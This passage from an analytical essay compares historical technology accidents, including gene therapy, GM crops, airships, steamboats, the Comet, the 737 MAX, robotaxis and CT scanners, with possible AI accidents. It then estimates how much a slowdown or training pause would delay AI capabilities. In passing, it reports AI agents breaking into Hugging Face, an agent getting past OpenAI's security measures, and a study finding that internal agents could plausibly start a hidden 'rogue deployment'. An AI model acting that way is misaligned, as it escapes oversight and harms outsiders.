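Other failures besides Gelsinger's death also held gene therapy back. Between 2002 and 2004, five of the 20 children in a European trial for an immune disorder developed leukaemia, and one died. That trial used a different kind of virus to carry the treatment, and the virus had inserted itself into the children's DNA beside a gene that can cause cancer. Researchers also stopped a promising haemophilia trial after immune reactions, according to The Scientist's *Gene Therapy's Fall and Rise (Again)*. James Wilson, who led the Pennsylvania institute, told Scientific American in *Tribulations of a Trial* that the field was heading for a difficult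 time anyway. He had a personal interest in thinking so, but the leukaemia cases support his view.

The gene therapy cases also show that the first shock did not stop the field everywhere or fix all its problems. Researchers who had learned the dangers of an adenovirus still did not know what a retrovirus would do. Similarly, an AI developer that blocks its agents' internet access after a break-in may learn little about how an agent could misuse access it legitimately has.

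The time did produce better methods. By 2000, many researchers were turning to "gutless" adenoviruses, stripped of their own genes. Others worked on adeno-associated viruses, a separate family that provokes the immune system less. Scientific American reports that Wilson's laboratory identified 120 new ones and sent them to 700 investigators around the world. In late 2017 the FDA approved Luxturna, which uses an adeno-associated virus to treat an inherited form of blindness. PLOS's *Gene Therapy Update Remembering Jesse Gelsinger* (2019) describes it as the first gene therapy the agency approved. The approval came 18 years after Gelsinger's death and 27 years after the first trial.

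Of the four cases, this one most resembles what people who want to slow AI have in mind. An accident exposed a specific technical danger. The riskiest work stopped, researchers spent years working on that danger, and the products that eventually reached patients used a safer method.

It is less certain that the delay caused the improvement. Nobody knows how fast researchers would have found better carriers if funding had continued, and a funding collapse normally means fewer people working on everything, including safety. The accident clearly changed which problem the remaining researchers worked on, but a much shorter halt might have done the same.

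Gene therapy also had two advantages that AI lacks. One was a regulator that could stop a trial immediately and refuse to approve a product until its maker showed it was safe enough. The other was that safety and success required much the same work. A carrier that sets off the immune system is dangerous and also tends to fail as a treatment, so anyone hoping to sell a gene therapy had to solve that problem. Some alignment research is also commercially useful, since customers want agents that follow instructions. But an agent can be very profitable while its developer has no idea how it would behave if it could escape supervision.

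People disagree about how long the caution lasted. Obasogie (2009) wrote in *Ten Years Later* that protections for trial volunteers were already weakening a decade after Gelsinger's death. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan told WHYY that he was still reminded of the death whenever somebody proposed trying a new treatment on people (*In clinical trials, the fate of Jesse Gelsinger echoes still*). A later article in Scientific American described the effort to control gene therapy's side effects as "far from over".

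### Crops that Europe rejected without a disaster

Companies began selling genetically modified (GM) crops widely in the mid-1990s, typically soybeans that survived a weedkiller or maize that produced its own insecticide. None caused anything comparable to Chernobyl or Gelsinger's death, yet Europe almost entirely stopped approving them.

European campaigners had been organising against genetic engineering since the 1980s. A series of events in the late 1990s then gave them a much larger audience:

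- In March 1996 the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people through beef, which officials had long called safe.
- Later that year, shipments of American soybeans that included GM beans began arriving in Europe.
- In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly.
- In August 1998 the biochemist Árpád Pusztai said on British television that experimental GM potatoes had harmed rats. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, later judged his study flawed.

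Mad cow disease had just shown people that officials could be badly wrong about food, so they put little trust in official assurances about GM crops. The disease had nothing to do with genetic modification, and the GM potatoes that Árpád Pusztai had fed to rats were not on sale. Campaigners nevertheless linked mad cow disease to GM food and pressed supermarkets to act, and several removed GM ingredients from their own brands. The European Union approved no new GM crops from October 1998 until May 2004. European farmers have grown very few since, apart from one insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

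British shoppers had been buying tomato paste clearly labelled as genetically modified since 1996, so Europe's rejection of the technology wasn't inevitable. Some caution would probably have come anyway, because several governments were already uneasy and most European farmers had little use for weedkiller-resistant soybeans. But such a sudden change is hard to explain without the campaigns and the scares.

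The effect of European restraint was also mostly local. Farmers worldwide planted under two million hectares of GM crops in 1996 and about 190 million in 2019, and Europe kept importing GM soybeans for animal feed. European restraint changed where farmers grew GM crops much more than whether they grew them, which is the kind of displacement that worries opponents of an AI slowdown.

Europe's delay led to some rules on labelling and tracing ingredients, but evidence that it made the crops themselves safer is much harder to find. Most of the experience that bore on their safety came from countries where people were growing and eating them, which fits Gans's assumption that societies learn about harms mainly through use.

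GM crops support Elmore's view that preparation matters more than the size of the disaster. A movement with an explanation, an organisation and a convenient target can use events only loosely connected to its cause. However, European shoppers gave up almost nothing by rejecting GM food, because the first GM crops mainly benefited farmers and seed companies, and ordinary soybeans tasted the same and cost about as much. By contrast, people who give up an AI agent have to go back to doing the work themselves.

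### The Hindenburg and the aeroplane

The German airship *Hindenburg* caught fire while landing in New Jersey on 6 May 1937. Thirty-six people died, and newsreels showed the fire around the world. Germany never ran a regular passenger airship service again. This looks like a simple case of one public accident ending an industry.

By then, though, little of the airship industry was left. Britain had abandoned its large airships after the R101 crashed in France in 1930, killing 48 people. The US Navy lost the *Akron* in 1933, with 73 deaths, and its sister ship two years later. The R101 and *Akron* crashes each killed more people than the *Hindenburg* fire, which was the last in this series of accidents. By 1937 only Germany was still carrying passengers across oceans in airships.

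Aeroplanes were also about to take over the one route where airships led. Pan American's flying boats carried paying passengers across the Pacific from 1936 and across the Atlantic from 1939. The Atlantic crossing took them about a day, while an airship needed two or three. War would have ended the German service in September 1939 in any case, so the fire probably shortened passenger airship travel by a little over two years.

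Nobody used those years to make airships much safer. Engineers already knew that the most important improvement was to replace hydrogen with helium, which doesn't burn. The United States controlled nearly all the world's helium and refused to sell Germany any before the *Hindenburg* flew. It refused again in 1938, after briefly considering a sale.

An accident can end a technology's use when customers have something better to switch to. AI is more like the aeroplane than the airship in this respect, because companies are mostly replacing older methods with it. But customers could still abandon a particular kind of AI, as they did the airship. If a series of break-ins discredited unattended agents and more closely supervised ones worked nearly as well, customers might switch permanently.

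### How common lasting restraint is

People remember these four cases because a technology stopped, so they can't show how often accidents hold technologies back. Airplanes had many more fatal accidents than airships, but their use kept growing.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* has looked for such cases more systematically. It collects cases where someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, last updated in October 2023, listed three that AI Impacts had investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine challenge trials. It listed 11 others as plausible but uninvestigated, including airships and GM crops. Airships are a doubtful candidate because the people most at risk were the passengers and crew.

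Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate, for instance by spraying particles that reflect sunlight. AI Impacts estimates that it could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion, yet scientists and campaigners have prevented even small experiments, although no accident had prompted them to. Their restraint relied heavily on the opinion of a small research community, and it weakened when the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo. Within two years, the number of papers on geoengineering had risen more than twentyfold.

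In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. Such trials might have made COVID vaccines available more than a month sooner, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines tested by slower methods. Opponents often cite the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. AI Impacts is unsure whether events like this cause the restraint or mainly give people who already object a memorable example. The voting evidence on Chernobyl suggests such events can do both.

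These cases may be weaker evidence that societies can resist temptation than the sums at stake suggest. AI Impacts doubts that anybody was tempted by the full amount, because most of the benefit of a cooler planet or an earlier vaccine would have gone to people who weren't paying for it. It estimates that Americans could save $16 billion a year on electricity by switching a fifth of their supply from coal to cheaply built nuclear power, but that saving would be spread over the whole country. Anthropic raised five times as much from investors in a single share sale. AI developers can collect a large part of the value they create, so they face a considerably stronger temptation.

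Regulators take the blame if they approve something harmful but get little credit if they approve something useful. This helps explain why restrictions on a technology can outlast the fear that prompted them. But AI developers in the United States don't yet need a regulator's approval to train a model.

In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the governance researcher Matthijs Maas describes a "surprising array" of promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. Maas has a list of about 160 candidates, many of which still need analysis. Some may have stalled because they worked badly, like early electric cars with their weak batteries.

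Even if all 160 cases are genuine, they don't give a rate of restraint, because nobody has counted the technologies that frightened people and went ahead anyway. The rate would be 16% if there were 1,000 frightening technologies in total, but 1.6% if there were 10,000. The list could also be too short, since ideas that researchers quietly dropped in the laboratory leave little trace. The cases show that lasting restraint is possible, but they can't establish the odds for AI.

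AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* is more optimistic than this evidence strictly justifies, although it concedes that most technologies never face a ban or stifling rules. It argues that frightening technologies face such restrictions more often, that most known worldwide pauses have lasted about 50 years, and that the successful ones took a concerted effort. It also disputes the claim that research moves abroad when one country restricts it, because clusters of skilled people, money and suppliers are hard to rebuild elsewhere, and even countries still building reactors mostly use designs from before 1970. If this is right, strict American rules slowed nuclear research worldwide.

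That is a difficulty for the displacement argument, but AI is harder to hold back. China already has several capable developers only months behind the American ones, and anyone can copy a finished model, unlike a power station. A reader of *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* added that companies can train and sell an AI system within a year, so policymakers will find it harder to give up the benefits than they did with nuclear power. The reader thought much would depend on what accidents AI had over the following few years.

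Limits on use slowed nuclear power partly because engineers had to build reactors to learn how to improve them. AI Impacts is very uncertain whether the same holds for AI, since developers may be able to reach dangerous capabilities with little deployment. It also points out that restraint ordinarily reduces a technology's use without ending it. Someone worried about nuclear waste can reasonably think that half as many power stations means half the problem, but if a single powerful AI system could endanger everyone, the degree of restraint achieved with nuclear power would not be enough.

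## Technologies that absorbed their accidents

Most technologies that hurt people stay in use, and many get safer as more people use them. Steamboats, jet airliners, self-driving taxis and medical scanners all had accidents that made the news. Each time, somebody changed a product, a company or a rule, and people kept using the technology. If AI agents follow this pattern, public failures could make them safer without giving alignment researchers much more time.

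### Steamboats

In the early nineteenth century, steamboats carried much of the traffic on the Mississippi and its tributaries, and their boilers sometimes exploded. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate that explosions killed about 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848.

Congress paid attention mainly after individual disasters. In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people near Memphis, and the federal government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers burst. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that water in an overheated boiler turned into explosive hydrogen. Several states passed their own inspection laws, starting with Alabama in 1826. These did almost nothing, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future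 Of An Explosion*, because they covered only travel within one state.

In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. Congress passed the country's first federal safety regulation that summer, but it was weak. Inspectors had to look at boilers twice a year, but the law didn't say what they should check. Their only pay for the job was $5 per visit from the boat's owner, so many inspections were careless or fraudulent. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence, but few people sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages.

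A stronger law took another 14 years. In the eight months before it passed, seven explosions killed more than 700 people, according to the reference article *Steamboat Act of 1852*. Under the new law the government paid the inspectors, who had to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. They could license engineers and pilots and order repairs. Every boat needed safety valves, one of them in a locked case so the crew couldn't tamper with it.

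The table adds up Langlois and colleagues' yearly figures for the western rivers. The second law took effect at the start of 1853.

| Period | Average person-miles per year | Explosions | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–38 | 0.4 billion | 63 | 735 | 25 |
| 1839–52 | 1.2 billion | 151 | 1,557 | 9 |
| 1853–60 | 2.6 billion | 47 | 578 | 3 |

The 1838 law probably didn't improve safety, although it looks effective in this table. Travel had been getting safer since the 1820s as craftsmen improved boilers and pumps, and when Langlois and colleagues allowed for that trend, they found no sign that the law had helped. In the eight years after the 1852 law, explosions per mile averaged about 60% below the level expected from the earlier trend. Some of that drop may be due to other changes around 1850, including better water gauges and a government report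 that finally spread the Franklin Institute's findings. The government printed 10,000 copies of that report, while the separate printing of the Institute's own report was only 500. Langlois and colleagues suspect that research did more for safety than regulation did.

Travel on the western rivers nearly tripled between 1839 and 1852, while boilers killed more than 1,500 people there. Fear evidently didn't keep passengers away, but it did eventually produce a useful law, with support from some of the steamboat owners it would regulate. They wanted the government to license engineers, possibly because careful owners would no longer have to compete with owners who hired unqualified engineers. The AI company employees who petitioned for help with pacing in 2026 had a similar problem.

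### The Comet and the 737 MAX

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers in May 1952. On 10 January 1954, one broke up in the air near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board, and the airline BOAC grounded its Comets the next day. Investigators suspected a fire but didn't know what had caused the crash. De Havilland made about 60 modifications to address the possible causes, and flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later, another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21. The British government then withdrew the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness.

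Engineers at the Royal Aircraft Establishment put a Comet's fuselage in a tank and pumped water in and out of it to imitate the changes in cabin pressure during a flight. The fuselage burst from metal fatigue after about 3,000 flights, counting both real and simulated ones. Each flight had stretched the metal slightly, and cracks had grown near the corners of windows and hatches, where the stress was much higher than the designers had calculated.

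The Comet is a rare case in which an accident clearly delayed a technology and engineers used the time well. No airline carried passengers by jet again until the Soviet Union introduced the Tupolev Tu-104 in September 1956. By the time a redesigned Comet crossed the Atlantic in October 1958, aircraft makers everywhere knew how to test for the fault. But engineers had found the fault within months, using one aircraft and a water tank. Most of the remaining delay came from building a new airliner.

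De Havilland lost the market anyway. Boeing's 707 entered service three weeks after the new Comet, and Boeing eventually built 1,010 of them, including the smaller 720, against 114 Comets of all types. Greater care explains only part of Boeing's success. The 707 was faster and carried many more passengers, and its prototype had flown in July 1954, before the Comet investigators published their findings. The accidents hurt de Havilland mainly by taking away the four years in which it would have had little competition.

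On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued instructions for pilots, Boeing started work on a software fix, and airlines kept flying the plane. On 10 March 2019 another bad sensor reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, which crashed, killing 157 people. The Comet had returned to service, and the MAX had stayed in service, on the basis of responses that didn't remove the fault. OpenAI's security measures of August 2026 look similar, because an agent got past them a month later.

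Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days of the second crash, and the FAA kept it on the ground for 20 months. Chinese airlines didn't fly it again until January 2023. Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors and to push the nose down only once, with a force that pilots could overcome. The grounding cost the company roughly $20 billion.

Airlines cancelled more than 600 orders for the MAX in 2020, though the pandemic was also a reason to cancel. Airlines later began ordering it again, with United ordering 200 in 2021 and Ryanair agreeing in 2023 to buy up to 300. Airbus, the obvious alternative, had already sold several years of production, so an airline that left Boeing faced a long wait. Air travel as a whole grew by about 4% in 2019, even though the MAX was grounded for most of the year.

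The FAA went further after a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. Nobody died, but the agency capped production of the MAX at 38 planes a month and didn't raise the limit until October 2025. No American regulator has comparable power over AI training.

### Robotaxis

In March 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software failed to identify her as a pedestrian, and Uber's safety driver was watching a television programme instead of the road. Uber stopped testing for nine months, restarted on a small scale, and sold its self-driving business in 2020. But in December 2018 Google's sister company Waymo opened a commercial robotaxi service in the Phoenix suburbs, including Tempe.

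Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, collapsed faster. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permits, saying among other things that Cruise had withheld video of the dragging. Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

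Waymo kept its permits and grew. It gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before and about three quarters of all the rides it had ever given. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that it was giving over 400,000 rides a week by February 2026. By October it operated in 15 American cities. Investors had put in another $16 billion, even though the Alphabet division that includes Waymo was losing about $2 billion a quarter.

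This is the best example here of a failure that moved business towards a more careful company, the reverse of displacement. But it happened because a regulator removed one of the two companies, Cruise, from the streets of San Francisco, not because customers compared safety records. Waymo was already a strong competitor and might have won without the accident, and nobody has counted how many of Cruise's riders it gained.

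The permit also made it riskier to hide an accident, because officials could demand the video and act on it. Cruise lost its permit partly because officials thought it had hidden something. An AI developer that reports its accidents, by contrast, can look worse than one that hides them.

Waymo has had trouble too, and stopped using freeways twice in 2026. It first stopped in May, recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles in June (Slashdot, 2026, *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely*), and returned to freeways at the end of July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a construction zone, and the next day one tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. Regulators compared these incidents with others from May. On 11 November, California called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and banned them from freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in every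 other city too (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The state will lift the ban once Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

The ban is narrow, since Waymo can still carry passengers on ordinary streets. The earlier freeway pause gives an idea of how much such a restriction might reduce ridership. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculated from state data that rides in California averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, 9% below June. They rose to a record 357,000 a week in September, with freeways open again. Hubbard thinks the pause may explain the summer dip.

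Over the same quarter, reported collisions fell from 291 to 201, although Waymo's cars drove 18% further. Waymo says its cars crash much less often than human drivers (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). That can be true even if the cars keep making one dangerous mistake, because an average would hide it. The regulator responded to such a mistake.

### Medical scanners after the overdoses of 2009

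*Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) tests whether bad publicity leads to more work on safety. It studies computed tomography (CT) scanners, which combine many X-ray images into a detailed picture of the inside of the body. In October 2009 the Cedars-Sinai hospital in Los Angeles disclosed that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation because staff had set a scanner wrongly. Investigators later found about 385 overexposed patients at six hospitals, and the *New York Times* published more than 20 articles on medical radiation over two years. The share of patients who thought a CT scan could raise their risk of cancer rose from 3% in a 2002 survey to 25% in a 2010 survey.

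Galasso and Luo looked at patents for radiation scanners from 2005 to 2015. They picked out eight categories of patent concerned with safety, such as shielding and control of the dose, and compared them with 132 categories concerned with everything else. Their method, called difference-in-differences, calculates

effect = change in safety patents − change in other patents

An industry-wide shock such as a recession should affect safety patents and other patents alike, and so cancel out of the comparison. After the scandal, each safety category gained about 1.8 patents a year relative to the other categories, on top of the 1.6 or so it would have had without the scandal, an increase of roughly 110%.

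Part of that figure could come from companies moving staff out of other scanner research, which would lower the comparison group's patent count. Galasso and Luo therefore repeated the calculation with medical devices less likely to be affected as the comparison group, and found increases of 56–87%. When they also excluded every company that patented in both fields, which removed more than half of the safety patents, the increase was 36%. The direction of the effect is therefore well supported, but its size is uncertain. Because safety patents started from a low base, even the largest estimate amounts to about 14 extra a year, in a field that produced around 400 other patents a year.

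Among patients covered by Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, doctors' orders for high-radiation procedures fell by about 20% relative to alternatives such as ultrasound, and they hadn't recovered by 2017. But hospitals bought safer equipment, and became about 25% more likely to replace or upgrade a CT scanner than a chest X-ray machine.

Manufacturers responded with some easy improvements, such as screens that display the dose and alarms for settings that are too high. They also made a harder one, a different way of calculating the image called iterative reconstruction, which can cut the dose by up to 90%. Engineers had known about it since the 1970s but had shelved it because it was slow, and at first radiologists disliked its over-smooth pictures. People in the industry told Galasso and Luo that before the scandal, doctors had mostly asked for better images. Afterwards,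 enough doctors cared about radiation to make the safer method worth selling. Regulators recommended only the easy improvements, and a bill in Congress to require certified operators never passed, so new rules can't explain most of the change.

This is encouraging for people who hope that failures will draw effort into AI safety. Companies that hadn't been involved in the accidents contributed, as did those that had. But the response was slow, and the rise in safety patents became statistically clear only in 2013. The largest manufacturers responded most strongly and seem to have gained market share, so an AI scandal might strengthen the leading developers.

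Whether AI would respond in the same way depends on how far it shares two features of scanners. First, a hospital can read a scanner's dose off a screen, so it knows what it is paying for. Customers of AI agents can likewise see approval buttons, activity logs and access limits, which help with containment, but they have no comparable number for alignment. Second, scanner makers already had a much safer method they could adopt. In Galasso and Luo's theoretical model, a scare shifts research towards safety whether or not much safer products are technically possible, but it increases total research only if they are. If they aren't, the scare mainly reduces work on risky products. For AI, that would mean a slowdown, which some people would welcome, but it wouldn't provide a method for alignment.

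### What the cases have in common

The table compares these five cases with the four technologies that lost years, and then adds AI agents.

| Case | Licence needed | Suppliers | Substitutes | Who bore the harm | Could engineers locate the fault? | Rival countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Held back** | | | | | | |
| Nuclear power (US) | Yes, for each plant | Four main reactor makers | Coal and gas | Neighbours and the wider public | Yes | France kept building |
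| Gene therapy | Yes, for each trial | Many laboratories | Often none | Trial volunteers | Partly, over several years | European trials had their own failures |
| GM crops (Europe) | Yes, for each crop | A few large seed companies | Ordinary crops | Nobody, as far as anyone has shown | No known fault | The Americas kept planting |
| Passenger airships | Yes | One by 1937 | Ships, then aeroplanes | Passengers and crew | The danger of hydrogen, yes | The US controlled the helium |
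| **Absorbed** | | | | | | |
| Steamboats | Barely, until 1853 | Many | Few at first | Passengers and crew | Slowly | None on these rivers |
| Comet | Yes | One at first | Propeller aircraft, later other jets | Passengers and crew | Yes, within months | American and Soviet jets |
| 737 MAX | Yes | Two main ones | Airbus, after a long wait | Passengers and crew | Yes | Europe, through Airbus |
| Robotaxis | Yes, in California | A few | Human drivers | Mostly pedestrians, in the worst cases | Usually, but fixes can fail | China has its own |
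| CT scanners | Yes | Five large ones | Ultrasound and MRI, for some uses | Patients | Yes | Makers from several countries sold to the same hospitals |
| **AI agents** | Not for training in the US | A few leaders, many imitators | People, or older AI | Often outsiders | The security gap, yes; the model's motives, rarely | China, months behind |

No single condition separates the two groups, and nine hand-picked cases couldn't prove that one did. Licensing doesn't separate them, for example, because regulators controlled nearly all of these technologies. A licence lets officials stop a product quickly, but it also lets them tell the company what to fix so the product can return. The MAX and Waymo's freeway service both fit that description. AI agents are closer to the steamboats of the 1840s. Their use is growing fast, the safety laws in force come mostly from individual states, and a serious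 accident doesn't automatically stop deployment.

The availability of substitutes probably matters more. Europeans gave up very little when they refused GM crops, and American utilities had more power stations than they needed. A river merchant in 1840 had no equally good alternative to the steamboat. A company that has reorganised its work around AI agents is in the same position, although it can easily change supplier. Gene therapy is a counterexample, because it stalled even though patients often had no alternative. At that stage, however, it had no paying customers in the United States, so it depended entirely on funders and regulators. Frontier AI also needs investors, but it already has customers who would protest against a slowdown.

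Victims of AI agents' break-ins have had less choice about the risk than airline passengers, who can refuse to board a MAX. Hugging Face, for example, never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. The pedestrians hit by Uber's and Cruise's cars hadn't agreed to the risk either, and they needed a regulator or a court to act for them. This is one reason California's lawsuit against OpenAI matters more than any boycott. Another is that the race models suggest developers wait longer when they pay for the harm themselves.

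In every case that ended well, someone found a specific fault and a way to remove it. AI developers can do this for a security gap, but rarely for whatever led the model to look for one. The Comet's real fault was also unknown when the plane returned to service in March 1954, but its engineers could at least gain time by grounding every Comet until they understood the problem.

Rivalry between countries makes it harder to slow AI after an accident than to slow aviation. Boeing and Airbus compete, but each needs approval from the other's regulator to sell in that market, and China was the first large country to ground the MAX. A company anywhere can download a Chinese AI model without asking a regulator.

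The comparison fails most seriously because withdrawing an AI model from customers may not prevent harm. Grounding an airliner prevents it from crashing, as switching off a scanner prevents it from overdosing patients. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in internal use, so keeping their model from customers would not have stopped them.

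## How much time a slowdown buys and what it is spent on

Developers use their models before they sell them, and they use some that they never sell, so slower sales need not slow research. Customers who hold back affect research mainly by reducing its funding, and that takes a long time.

### From sales to capability

A developer spends some of its revenue directly on chips and salaries. Revenue also attracts investors, whose money pays for chips and data centres in advance. Builders then have to finish the data centres, and researchers have to train and test a model in them.

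Suppose weak sales take three months to discourage investors, the data centre they would have funded takes a year to build, and training takes another three months. Capability growth would then slow 18 months after sales did. In a November update on AI capabilities for METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would double five times, or grow 32-fold, in those 18 months.

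Lost sales could temporarily speed up research. If a developer uses 60% of its chips to serve customers and 40% for research, a 10% fall in customer use frees 6% of its chips. Moving those to research would give researchers 15% more computing power until the developer ran short of money.

Sales have also been growing so fast that developers' revenue would still rise sharply even if growth slowed a lot. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier AI revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. If cautious customers had held growth in 2025 to the 2024 rate, revenue that year would have been about a third lower, but still more than three times the previous year's.

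Investors who lose patience could change what developers work on as well as how much they spend. *Finance and AI Timelines*, an essay responding to *AI 2027*, expects investors to demand profits in the next bear market. Developers would then focus on products such as customer service agents and work less on an AI that can do AI research, because that work pays off only if it leads to general AI. The essay assumed that the two goals need very different skills. But businesses have since spent heavily on programming agents, which are also useful for AI research, so a demand for profits would now redirect less effort than the essay expected.

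Commenters on the essay questioned parts of this forecast. One thought OpenAI's investors had little desire to make it stop racing, and that it could improve its profits mainly by cutting research spending. Another expected large technology companies or governments to continue frontier research if the start-ups ran out of money.

### Models that customers never see

Developers' unreleased models are often better than anything customers can buy. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's recent acceleration is clear only with its internal models included. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Someone looking only at released models could see one jump and otherwise steady progress.

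In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing some models to selected partners first, but developers can keep using a model internally during such a delay. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate doubled over a period that included both of OpenAI's training pauses.

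Internal use was a known danger before the break-ins. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge.

A failure in internal use can slow research much more directly than a loss of sales, because the developer may stop using the model. OpenAI did this in July and again in September. Its researchers immediately lost some of their tools, without investors or data-centre builders having to react first.

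### What a 25-day halt costs

OpenAI's two training pauses lasted at most 25 days in total. To see the most that such a halt could achieve, imagine that every leading developer had stopped all frontier work for that long. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, so

doublings lost = 25 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.23

horizon compared with no halt = 2^(−0.23) ≈ 0.85

The halt would make time horizons about 15% shorter at any later date. The best public models now reach about 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, so with the halt they would have reached about 23. Every later level of capability would arrive 25 days late if progress after the halt was as fast as it would have been without it.

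The 15% loss doesn't depend much on how METR analysed its data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, which puts the loss between 13% and 16%. The horizons are less certain, since a systematic error in those times could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way.

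It matters more whether METR's tasks resemble real research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with OpenAI's and Google's records of their own work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If horizons for real research doubled only every seven months, a 25-day halt would leave them about 8% shorter than they would otherwise be. The halt would still delay each milestone by 25 days, but developers would give up less progress than if horizons doubled faster.

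A pause at one company can delay the frontier by less than it delays the company, because the most advanced developer sets the frontier. If the leader is ten days ahead and stops for 25, its closest competitor overtakes it and the frontier is delayed by only ten days. When two developers are level and both pause, the frontier is delayed by the shorter of the two pauses, even if they don't overlap. If a third developer keeps working, the delay can't exceed the time by which it trailed the leaders. Google disclosed no pause that summer, so even if OpenAI and Anthropic had each lost a month, the frontier would have lost a month only if Google was at least that far behind.

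Most kinds of work also continued during the pauses. OpenAI's longest measure, the hold on its largest reinforcement learning run, lasted less than six weeks. It ended on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Meanwhile, the company continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. The run was for future versions of Astra, so it may have contributed to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released about 11 weeks after restarting the run.

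Progress can continue when one kind of training stalls. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Its models still became much more capable, mostly through later stages of training and the shift to models that reason before they answer.

Pretraining then caught up quickly. Researchers measure its progress by loss, or log-perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so when it solved the problem it could apply two years of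 accumulated research and computing power at once. gw offers this as a simple default explanation, not an established fact. If it is right, a developer that pauses one kind of training can later recover much of the lost time.

### A year of slower growth in computing

A loss of funding would probably slow the growth of computing power for a year or more without stopping it. Suppose computing power normally grows by a factor *g* each year, but grows by a smaller factor *s* for *T* years before recovering. During the slowdown it grows by *s* to the power *T*. At the normal pace, that growth would have taken *T* × ln *s* / ln *g* years, and the rest of the time is the delay:

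delay = T × (1 − ln s / ln g)

If the computing power of chips sold doubles every nine months, as Epoch AI estimates, *g* is about 2.5. If a scare among investors cut *g* to 1.5 for one year, computing power would rise by 50% in that year. That increase would normally take 5.3 months, so the delay is 6.7 months. This is eight times as long as a 25-day halt, even though work would continue throughout the year.

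Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connect computing power to capability. In their model, a model's time horizon depends on the computing power used to train it and on the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need computing power. Both computing power and time horizons had grown at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and together with the model's assumptions this implies

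future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future computing growth ÷ past computing growth)

Growth here means the exponential growth rate, so if computing power takes twice as long to double, the time horizon does too. The delay formula therefore also applies to time horizons, and the year of slow growth in the example would delay each later milestone by 6.7 months.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members were built with nearly the same methods but different amounts of computing power. Horizons rose with computing power at a similar rate in both families. However, the rise slowed a little at the highest levels of computing power, and two families are not much evidence.

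They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, which imply that its computing power will grow more slowly after about 2028.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability | About 2 years |
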